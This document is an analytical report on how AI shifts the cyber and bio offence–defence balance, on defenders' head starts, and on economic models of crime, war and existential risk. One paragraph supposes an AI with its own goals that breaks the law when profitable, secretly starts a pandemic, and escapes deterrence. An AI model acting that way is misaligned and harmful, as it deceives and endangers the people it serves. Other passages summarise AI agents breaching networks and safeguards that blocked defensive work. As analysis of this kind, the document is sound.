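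People can also wrongly blame a new capability for harm. Microsoft 365, several American banks and the country's air traffic system failed in the days around the FBI's notice, and many people suspected ARTEX. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence of a link, and officials traced some of the failures to ordinary faults. According to *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (WPXI, 2026), American officials do believe that hackers used ARTEX to enter an unclassified system of the CIA and at least two other agencies, but investigators haven't confirmed who was responsible.

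The lack of a mass-casualty attack is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If the chance of such an attack were 5 per cent a year, there would still be about an 86 per cent chance of three years without one. The models that worry biologists most have been available for much less than three years.

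## Whether defenders can use a head start

A dangerous capability can arrive early and still do little harm if defenders have protections in place before attackers can use it. Most attackers who used ARTEX chose models well behind the best at the time, so defenders with early access to a better model may have months to prepare. How much harm an early capability does depends partly on what defenders can get done in those months.

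### When more effort helps the defender

The *offence–defence balance* is how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders. Scholars of war often express it as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the ratio is three to one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that the balance between offense and defense can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because an invader can go round it, but a wall twice as long might stop the invasion. In 1940 Germany went round the Maginot Line, the fortifications on France's eastern border, which France had not extended, partly because of the cost. France might have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

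Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, each searching at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders haven't found, so on average

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If a system has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders search equally hard, attackers have 9 usable flaws when each side finds 10, because defenders have probably found only one of the same ten. Attackers have 25 usable flaws when each side finds 50, but only 9 when each side finds 90. An AI tool that improves both sides' searches equally therefore helps attackers until defenders are finding half the flaws, and helps defenders after that.

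The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that no new flaws appear. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would favour defenders, but new code creates new flaws, which favours attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would win decisively if they could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers added more.

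These figures also hold only if defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a share *r*, the formula becomes *A* × (1 − *rD*/*N*). The table applies it to the same 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix three-quarters | If they fix half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 31 | 38 |
| 75 | 19 | 33 | 47 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 50 |

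If defenders fix half or less of what they find, better search tools keep helping attackers and never come to favour defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that the favourable result assumes companies will invest in defence, which many organisations don't do.

### Eighteen asymmetries

Attackers and defenders also do different jobs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that computer networks favour defence and nine that they favour attack.

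| Advantages of defenders | Advantages of attackers |
|---|---|
| They design the network | They need only one success |
| They can limit the damage and recover from it | They choose whom to strike |
| They can watch everything on the network | They choose when to strike |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford | They choose what to steal or break |
| Attackers have to get past every layer of defence | Targets are easy to find |
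| There are more defenders, who share what they learn | Defenders have to keep their systems running |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk retaliation | Many systems repeat the same mistake |
| Most attacks are illegal | One failure can spread through connected systems |

AI could strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so Lohn doesn't think there is a single answer to whether it will help attackers or defenders. If expert-level AI became widely available, a small company could protect itself as well as a large one does now. But AI also speeds up attacks, which would give defenders less time to respond.

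Defenders could gain more from speed than attackers, because attackers already exploit newly published flaws quickly, while defenders are often slow to install the fixes. But that gain depends on removing human delays, such as the month a manager might take to approve each update.

Defenders can also have AI scan a gigabyte of their own software, whereas an intruder who copied that much data out of the network would risk detection. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source software, which attackers can download and study on their own machines.

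### A short advantage for attackers

Several researchers expect AI to help attackers for a while and defenders in the long run. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that AI is good at spotting unusual patterns, which defence depends on, but bad at the creativity and deception that attacks require. Large security companies can also train their models on data from all their clients. But organisations are slow to adopt these tools, so he expects attackers to find many easy targets for a time.

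His main example is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out 17,600 actions within four days, and Hugging Face, which was using AI agents of its own, noticed them quickly because they tried so many things at once. This supports his claim about detection, but the agents had already broken in by the time they were noticed. AI's lack of creativity also may not last. GPT-6.2 Astra found its own way through AISI's Zero Energy network, although the test is weaker evidence about deception because no staff were watching for intruders.

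A 2026 consultation by the US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about timing. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, the consultation concluded that AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term, but could favour defenders later if organisations find and repair flaws continuously instead of in occasional campaigns. It called for governments to shorten the dangerous period in between.

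Sayash Kapoor, who generally expects AI's effects to be gradual, also worries about this period. According to a Romanian summary by the news agency Mediafax, he told WIRED in November 2026 that AI could give attackers a temporary advantage over the next few years because defences take time to adapt.

The first half of the forecast already has some support. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* reports that security workers called October 2026 "Black October" because AI was exposing flaws faster than many of them could make repairs. The second half is still a prediction, and it depends on defenders finding most flaws and fixing them.

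### Letting defenders go first

Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting who may use a model, which applies differential technology development to access instead of research. Project Glasswing restricted access to Mythos Preview in this way. At the launch, Anthropic (2026) said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose software is so widely used that one fix can protect millions of people.

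OpenAI offers specially tuned models to a broader group of vetted security companies and researchers through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In September it also limited the full hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, Axios reported. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, according to The Free Press Journal.

These restrictions can also hinder defenders. According to Maschmeyer, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack on its network, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it had to use Chinese open-weight models.

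Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the US government should build on the companies' programmes. They use "differential access" to mean shaping who can use models with hacking ability so that defenders benefit more than attackers. The government would negotiate early access for its agencies, their contractors and the operators of essential services, and help them use it.

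That help could matter as much as access. A water company may have nobody who can connect a new model to its systems, and Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore want agreements to cover cheaper models too. They also warn that a restricted model is an attractive target for thieves, so the defenders' lead depends on the security of the developer and every partner.

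### What defenders found and fixed

Project Glasswing shows how much defenders can do with access alone. Besides the project partners' work, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. The table tracks those that Anthropic rated high or critical severity.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model as high or critical | 6,202 |
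| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and at least high severity | 1,094 |
| High- or critical-severity flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had repaired | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked, so the fifth row isn't simply part of the fourth.

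Maintainers had repaired about 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them. The slow work now came after a flaw was found. People had to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check that nobody had already fixed it and write a report. Then the maintainers, many of them volunteers, had to write the repair, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Several said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

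Companies fixing their own code were faster. Claude Security, a tool that looks for flaws and suggests repairs, ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which is less capable than Mythos Preview. Within three weeks of its launch, customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says these companies were faster because they didn't have to report the flaws to somebody else and wait. That suggests how the work is organised can matter more than how capable the model is, although many of the flaws may have been minor.

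The security expert Bruce Schneier is suspicious of Anthropic's figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, he objects that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that the company was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic replies that it counted few repairs because many reports were recent, it had probably missed some repairs, and maintainers really were overloaded. Developers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details, so a count taken in May was bound to look low.

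Schneier is right that outsiders can't assess flaws they can't see, but publishing the details before there is a fix could help attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that openness about software usually favours defenders, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity encourages programmers to fix them. His argument is weaker when programmers already have more reports than they can handle.

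In response to the bottleneck, Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

### How long the head start lasts

AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt give a range of three to seven months for Chinese models in general. Once an open-weight model has an ability, its developer can't take the ability back or reliably stop attackers from using it.

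Defenders' lead can be shorter than four to seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on security tests within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, so attackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards might not have had to wait for a comparable open-weight model. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 didn't wait for an open-weight model either. The four-to-seven-month estimate is therefore reasonable only for abilities that every leading developer keeps from attackers.

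Suppose defenders get a new model in month 0 and find a serious flaw immediately. Checking and reporting it takes a month, and writing the fix takes two weeks, the average in Anthropic's project. The fix is ready in month 1.5, but it protects a computer only after somebody installs it. Attackers get an equally good open-weight model in month 4 or month 7 and can use the flaw immediately.

| Time to install the repair | Protection in place | Exposure window if attackers are 4 months behind | If they are 7 months behind |
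|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Month 2 | None | None |
| 3 months | Month 4.5 | 2 weeks | None |
| 6 months | Month 7.5 | 3.5 months | 2 weeks |
| 12 months | Month 13.5 | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Never | Never | No end | No end |

With a head start of either four or seven months over attackers, a web browser that updates itself is safe, but a hospital machine that isn't updated for a year is exposed. Writing the repair in a day instead of two weeks would shorten the hospital's exposure by only about two weeks. To prevent any exposure, the hospital would have to install the update within about 2.5 months with the four-month head start, or 5.5 months with the seven-month one.

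The table also underestimates how long slow organisations are exposed, because it assumes attackers have to find the flaw with their own model. They may instead find it by comparing the software before and after the repair, so a repair that protects most people can make things worse for those who don't install it. If the comparison takes two weeks, attackers can strike from month 2, and the hospital that waits a year to install the repair is exposed for 11.5 months, however far behind the open-weight models are.

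The number of flaws is another problem. Anthropic estimates that its May scans found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. Maintainers would have to fix about 560 a month to repair them all in seven months, or about 980 a month to do it in four. By 22 May they had fixed 75 in total.

### Systems that can't update quickly

Hospitals and utilities often have good reasons to delay software updates. Their systems have to run continuously, and a faulty update can shut them down just as an attack can. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted many other industries.

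The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Anthropic Mythos* argues that defence is limited by how quickly an organisation can change the software it runs, rather than by money or access to models. This fits the worked example, in which the longest delays are mostly installation time. It also suggests that a longer head start would achieve little at organisations that don't plan to use it.

These organisations can protect themselves in other ways, none of which requires knowing in advance which flaw attackers will use. They can disconnect a vulnerable machine from the internet, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep backups or manual controls so that a break-in does less damage. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt recommend developing AI systems that suggest such measures when an update isn't practical. Maschmeyer also suggests setting traps for attacking agents, such as false information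 or pointless tasks that use up their owner's money.

Organisations have less reason to pay for protection when others bear the losses. A hospital may save money by postponing an upgrade, while its patients suffer most of the harm if an attack closes the emergency department. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that markets have kept losses from everyday attacks manageable but are bad at pricing rare disasters. It notes that in 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's wouldn't cover severe attacks backed by states. If markets do price rare disasters badly, the slowest organisations would use early access only if it came with liability rules, subsidies or legal deadlines for updates.

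### Why biology is different

Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Defenses against a biological attack include vaccines, systems that detect outbreaks, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and each takes a different amount of time to put in place.

A head start would help defenders against a known threat such as smallpox, because governments could store vaccines in advance. It would help much less against a new pathogen, because developers usually can't design a vaccine until they have identified the pathogen. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses.

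Detection can start before an attack and needn't depend on guessing which pathogen will be used. Detecting an outbreak early matters because diseases can spread quickly. If infections double every week, noticing an outbreak four weeks sooner means one-sixteenth as many people are infected when the response begins. But governments first have to build the laboratories and train the staff, which could take years.

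Screening DNA orders is the closest of the three to repairing a flaw, because it can stop an attack before anyone is infected. But if 95 per cent of suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for one that doesn't, so persuading the last few suppliers to screen matters more than persuading the first few. Screening can also miss a dangerous sequence that isn't on any list.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, but their reasoning suggests that attackers may keep an advantage for longer in biology than in software. Defenders can hope to find nearly all the flaws in a program, while the number of possible pathogens is enormous and a vaccine against one may not work against another. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Defenders may not overcome this advantage even with a better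 model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-predicting model that can't easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

Attackers in biology also need more time, which could give defenders a longer head start than in computer security, but governments have failed to act on long warnings before. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report, from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, that put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 panels and commissions have recommended improvements since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never made most of those improvements. Even after COVID-19, they funded only a fraction of what was needed.

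### Signs that defence is gaining

Repeated scans of the same software would directly test Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The older model had evidently missed many flaws. If each new model found fewer serious flaws than the last, even in software that programmers kept changing, defenders would be getting close to finding them all. Investigators could also check what share of the flaws used in real attacks were new to defenders. A falling share would show that defenders were finding flaws first, though it wouldn't show that anyone had installed the fixes.

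The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is a less reliable sign, because the total number exploited matters more. The share has historically been about 1 per cent a year, according to VulnCheck figures in FedTech's *How Does AI Affect Cyber Resilience for Federal Agencies?* (2026). It was 1.3 per cent for the AI-assisted discoveries that VulnCheck counted, so those flaws don't yet look unusually dangerous. But if AI led to ten times as many published flaws and the share stayed the same, attackers would exploit ten times as many.

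The most useful comparison for the exposure window is between the open-weight lag and the time the slowest tenth of hospitals and utilities take to install an urgent repair. An average across all organisations would hide the ones most at risk. If the slowest tenth needed a year, as in the worked example, a lag of four to seven months would leave them exposed. If they needed six weeks, and developers could keep their best models away from attackers for at least four months, most of them would be protected before an equally capable open-weight model appeared. They would still need to install each repair before attackers could learn from it.

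In biology, governments could measure the share of DNA suppliers that screen every order, the time from the first infection to an alarm, and the time from identifying a pathogen to vaccinating most of the population. They could test screening and detection without waiting for an attack, by placing disguised orders for harmless sequences that resemble dangerous ones and by running unannounced outbreak exercises. Vaccination is harder to rehearse, but they could time part of the process with each new flu strain.

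## Why abundance might or might not weaken the motive for harm

While defences make attacks less likely to succeed, abundance might reduce the number of people who want to attack by giving people better things to do and more to lose. This argument draws on two social science theories, one about why people commit crimes and one about why countries go to war.

### Crime as a choice

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker proposed that people weigh up breaking the law much as they weigh up taking a job. In a simple version of his model, a person offends when the gain exceeds the expected penalty plus the lawful income they give up:

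*G* > *pF* + *wT*

Here *G* is the gain, *p* the chance that the police catch the offender, *F* the cost of the penalty, *w* the offender's hourly wage in lawful work and *T* the hours the crime takes.

Suppose a fraud brings in $2,000 and takes 40 hours, with a 10 per cent chance of a penalty that would cost the offender $8,000. The expected penalty is $800. Someone who earns $25 an hour also gives up $1,000 in wages, so the fraud leaves them $200 ahead on average. At $75 an hour, the lost wages are $3,000, and honest work pays better. This is the *opportunity cost effect*, the fall in harmful activity when lawful activity pays better. Prosperity may also make the penalty more severe for the offender, because someone with a good life outside prison loses more by going there.

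AI could weaken the opportunity cost effect by making crimes quicker to commit. If an agent cuts the offender's own work on the fraud from 40 hours to one, then even at $75 an hour the total cost is only $875, and the fraud is profitable again. The hacker who attacked websites with Cairn left the agents to work for hours, so the attacks took little time that could have gone to paid work. Abundance would then have to deter such people mainly by giving them more to lose if the police caught them.

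### More to lose from war

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why countries fight when they could settle for the likely result and avoid the losses of fighting. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, each has a half chance of winning a war, and each would lose 15 by fighting. Each expects to gain 35 from war, so both would prefer to war any division that gives each side between 35 and 65. A richer world has more cities and factories to destroy, so each side could lose more. If those losses rise to 30 and the territory is still worth 100, the acceptable divisions run from 20 to 80, which should make agreement easier.

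Fearon explained wars by obstacles to bargaining, and abundance doesn't remove them. Leaders bluff about their strength and may not trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose two countries with even odds of winning a war dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting. One expects its rival to pull so far ahead in AI that its own chance of winning will fall to 10 per cent next year. Fighting now is worth 35 to the country falling behind, while waiting would bring it at most 25, because the rival would rather fight than concede more. It therefore has a reason to attack now. If each side would lose 30 by fighting, attacking now would be worth only 20 and waiting could bring as much as 40. Abundance can therefore weaken the motive to attack here too, by giving both countries more to lose, provided the rival offers more than 20.

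Abundance can also encourage threats. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) models two sides that can each challenge the other, which commits the challenger to conflict unless the other side gives way. When both sides have more to lose from conflict, both become more hawkish, because challenges become more worthwhile. There might therefore be more threats in a rich world, even if fewer of them ended in war.

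Some people apply the same reasoning to AI systems that have goals of their own. If an AI about as capable as a person wanted to make paperclips, people could shut it down if they caught it stealing. It might therefore make more paperclips by owning property and trading openly, if the law allowed that. Critics reply that it would still break the law whenever a crime was profitable enough and hard enough to trace. An AI can't fall ill, so it might secretly start a pandemic if it stood to gain from the aftermath. People couldn't bargain to prevent an attack they didn't know about. Punishment would also be less likely to deter a more capable system.

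### A contest for a prize

The examples so far keep the prize fixed, but a richer world also has more to steal. Economists study this with models in which people divide limited resources between "guns" and "butter" (Chowdhury, 2025, *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*).

Suppose two sides have 100 units of effort each. One spends *x* on fighting and the other spends *y*. They divide a prize *V* in proportion to the effort they put into fighting, and each earns *A* for every unit it keeps for lawful work. The first side ends up with

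*Vx* / (*x* + *y*) + *A*(100 − *x*)

An extra unit of fighting wins it *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² more of the prize and costs it *A* in lost earnings. It should add effort until the two are equal:

*Vy* / (*x* + *y*)² = *A*

The other side faces the same choice, so both choose the same amount. Putting *y* = *x* turns the left-hand side into *V*/(4*x*), and therefore

*x* = *V* / (4*A*)

| Case | Prize *V* | Earnings per unit *A* | Effort each side spends on fighting |
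|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1 | 25 |
| Lawful work pays ten times as much | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |
| The prize also grows tenfold | 1,000 | 10 | 25 |
| Only the prize grows tenfold | 1,000 | 1 | 100 (all of it) |
| Lawful work pays half as much | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

The second row shows the opportunity cost effect. The third adds the *prize effect*, the rise in harmful activity when there is more to seize, and the two effects cancel exactly. In this model, abundance reduces fighting only if it makes what people can earn grow faster than what they can seize.

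Less fighting doesn't necessarily mean less damage, either. If AI makes each unit of fighting ten times as destructive, a drop from 25 units to 2.5 leaves the total damage unchanged.

Poor countries have more civil wars, and civil wars tend to break out after incomes fall. People often explain the first pattern by saying that the poor give up little by fighting. In *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) use a formal model to show that this explains why wars follow a fall in income, but not why poor countries have more of them.

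The contest above gives the same two results. In a country that is always poor, both earnings and the prize are small, so there is no more fighting than in a rich one. In a bad year, earnings fall but the prize hardly changes, because it includes control of the country's income in later years. In the last row of the table, fighting doubles when earnings halve. Chassang and Padró i Miquel add that fear makes bad years worse when neither side knows exactly how the economy is doing. Their *Mutual fear and civil war* (2008) treats attacks by aggressive groups and by groups that only want security as responses to the same temporary conditions.

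This suggests that the period before abundance could be more dangerous than abundance itself. Once people expect whoever controls AI to become enormously rich, the prize grows right away, while their wages stay the same. This is the case in the fourth row, where each side puts everything into fighting. Wages might even fall for a time if AI replaces workers before it makes goods much cheaper.

### Goods that stay scarce

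In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described "positional goods", which people value partly because others can't have them. A town has only one mayor, and a quiet beach stops being quiet once everybody can afford to go there. Economic growth can't supply more of these goods, so richer people offer more for them.

If the supply of land is fixed and people always spend a fifth of their income on it, a tenfold rise in incomes raises the price of land tenfold. In the contest model, *V* then rises in step with *A*, and fighting stays at 25. Some disputes over territory have even less to do with material need. Two religions may claim the same holy site, for example, and cheap food and housing wouldn't make that site less scarce.

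However, people mostly compete for status peacefully, and they can invent new ways to gain it, as when ten chess clubs produce ten champions. Many people also care more about their standing among friends than about their place in the world. Positional goods are a good reason to expect rivalry to survive abundance, but a weaker reason to expect rivals to kill each other.

### Motives without a price

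In Becker's model, the gain from a crime can be the satisfaction of revenge or of serving a cause, as well as money. If that satisfaction is large enough, no realistic wage outweighs it. Greater wealth also lets a fanatic spend more on the cause.

Abundance could still make it harder for fanatics to act. A violent group needs recruits, suppliers and somewhere to meet, and some of the people who would have helped for money might no longer need it. But AI agents could take over much of this work, particularly in hacking. The group's leaders, whom abundance is least likely to change, could then use agents to replace the helpers it is most likely to win over.

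The number of people willing to cause mass destruction may also have to fall a long way before the risk drops much. Bostrom thought that halving this group, which he called the "apocalyptic residual", would do little to reduce the risk from a devastating weapon that is easy to use. On the same assumptions, removing nine-tenths of the group would eliminate only about 17 to 33 per cent of the risk.

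### Giving ability to people who had only the motive

Amodei worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI may give the ability to cause mass death to people who previously had only the motive. In passages that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he describes most individual attackers as "disturbed individuals" who behave unpredictably and irrationally. He thinks the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI that makes killing easier. Becker's model should be worst at predicting their decisions.

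Suppose 100,000 trained biologists can make a certain pathogen, and one in 10 million of them would use it. The expected number of attackers is 0.01. Biologists have careers to lose, which may be part of the reason so few are willing. Now suppose AI gives the same ability to 10 million other people, of whom one in a million is willing. The expected number rises to about ten. If abundance halves the willingness of the new group, about five remain. Lowering the expected number of attackers from the new group to 0.01 would take a thousandfold reduction in willingness.

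These figures are invented to show how large a change in motive would be needed to offset a wide spread of ability. The trial with novices in 2025 found no clear sign that AI had given them this ability. Amodei also notes that many terrorists are relatively well educated, so good prospects don't always prevent violence. New technology could even create motives. He fears that advances in biology may allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which might attract someone who would never release a disease that could kill their own family.

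### Who gets the wealth

Abundance can change the motives only of people who share in it. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. Drago and Laine fear that companies and governments would similarly lose their reasons to invest in people if AI did most of the work.

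The contest model can include this inequality. If one side earns *A* and the other earns *B*, adding their two conditions together gives total fighting of *V*/(*A* + *B*), of which the side earning *A* contributes

*x* = *VB* / (*A* + *B*)²

Suppose the prize is 1,000, the rich side earns 10 and the poor side still earns 1. The rich side then spends about 8 units on fighting and the poor side about 83. If both earned 10, they would spend 25 each. Wealth that only one side can earn but both can seize therefore produces much more fighting than the same wealth shared fairly. If the prize had stayed at 100, total fighting would have been about 9 units, so the increase in fighting comes from inequality combined with a larger prize.

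The model assumes that a unit of effort is equally effective on both sides. A rich side with AI-run police or weapons might defeat most attacks, though the poor side would have as much reason as before to want what the rich side has.

Sharing the wealth as an unconditional payment wouldn't change the motive to fight in this model, because people would keep the payment whether or not they fought. A payment that people lose if they offend would deter them, as would a job they can't do from prison. But the model assumes that an extra $1,000 is worth as much to a comfortable person as to a hungry one. If it is worth less to the comfortable person, even an unconditional payment makes the prize less tempting.

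### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Wealth might protect people even if nobody's motives improved, because a rich society can afford to give up more for safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) summarises this as "Safety is a luxury." The paper is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

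If risk depends only on the level of technology, faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. This holds only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero as technology advances. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in the end, however fast progress is.

To explain why the risk might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to sacrifice. The yearly risk, or hazard rate, is

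*δ* = *δ̄A*^*α* *x*^*β*

In this formula, *A* is the level of technology, which also sets how much society could consume, and *x* is the share it does consume. Society uses the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The constant *δ̄* scales the risk. They assume that *α* is positive, which makes technology dangerous if policy stays the same, and that *β* is greater than both *α* and 1.

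With *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, a society that doubles its technology and consumes the same share of its output doubles its risk. If it instead keeps its consumption at the old level and puts everything extra into safety, the share it consumes, *x*, halves and so does the risk. If *β* were no larger than *α*, even this wouldn't reduce the risk.

People who can afford more safety won't necessarily buy it. The main condition for long-term survival in the model is that *γ* > 1, where *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if *γ* is 1 and to a quarter if *γ* is 2. Above 1, a rich society gains so little from consuming more that it eventually shifts enough resources to safety. At 1 or below, the risk doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner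 think the evidence favours a value above 1.

The risk then rises before it falls. Works in Progress' *Securing posterity* compares this to the "environmental Kuznets curve", a theory that pollution grows as a country industrialises and shrinks once it is rich. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, where *γ* is 1.5 and technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and rises for about another 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. By their formula, the risk eventually falls by 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve, and consumption grows by 0.8 per cent a year instead of 2.

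### Where the safety argument could fail

The result depends on safety policy keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves on a fixed schedule regardless of technology. With slow technological growth, the total risk is finite and humanity has some chance of survival. If technology grows faster than a certain rate, that chance falls to zero. AI could produce this situation if it sped up dangerous research while laws and institutions improved at their usual pace.

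Risk may also come from the act of developing something new, as in Bostrom's urn. Doing experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged if each one is equally dangerous however many others are under way, but it can increase the risk if experiments are more dangerous when they happen together. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is an argument against stopping altogether, but it leaves open whether AI is now moving faster than the safest rate.

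*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. Its reference scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, with half the cumulative hazard coming from time spent at each level of capability and half from the advances themselves. If the same advances took twice as long and nothing else changed, the chance would rise to 87.5 per cent, but if safety researchers could use the extra time to halve both hazards throughout, it would fall to about 65 per cent.

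The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model, in which consumption caused the risk. According to a summary of his argument, he thinks technology is the more plausible source of the worst risks, so there would be less reason to expect rich societies to reduce them. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it answers his objection. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* says the conclusions should change readers' minds only a little. It calls the earlier hazard formula "a vast simplification", and the new formula is just as simple.

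A more serious difficulty is that no single planner runs the world. One objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the earlier model, is that countries may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. A careful country then risks losing its independence as well as giving up consumption. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure and institutions as well as the technology.

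People who want safety might also lose the power to buy it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an economy run by AI systems whose values people can no longer change. If those values became fixed before anyone realised that growing consumption was dangerous, the AI systems might never take the precautions a human planner would.

### How much risk people would accept

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for the sake of faster growth. He is a different economist from the Jones whose model of research bottlenecks limited AI's effect on discovery. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by *g* and carries a risk *δ* of killing everyone. People should continue as long as

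*v* ≤ *g* / *δ*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000.

If annual growth (*g*) is 10 per cent and the annual risk of extinction (*δ*) is 1 per cent, people should use AI until the value of life (*v*) reaches 10. When *γ* is 1, *v* rises so slowly that this takes 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. When *γ* is 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If *δ* is 2 per cent, people should stop when *v* reaches 5, but it is already 6, so they shouldn't start.

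Because *v* rises with wealth, richer people should be more cautious. With *γ* at 2 and the same 10 per cent growth, the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 per cent, someone with half that consumption up to 4 per cent, and someone with twice as much only 0.8 per cent. This supports the idea that safety is a luxury, and it means people have the most reason to take risks with AI before it has made them rich.

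In Charles Jones's second model, people risk extinction once, when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. A "singularity" here means that consumption immediately becomes infinite, and the health gain halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and health gain | Singularity | Singularity and health gain |
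|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do. Longer life justifies much more risk, since it directly offsets the risk of death. A lower discount rate, which means caring more about the future, strengthens both results. With *γ* at 2, lowering the rate cuts the risk worth accepting for a singularity from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives are not extended, but raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent if they are.

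People could accept dangerous AI for the promise of a longer life even if they would not accept it for money. If ordinary medicine had already extended their lives, they would have less to gain from taking the risk, as in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence.

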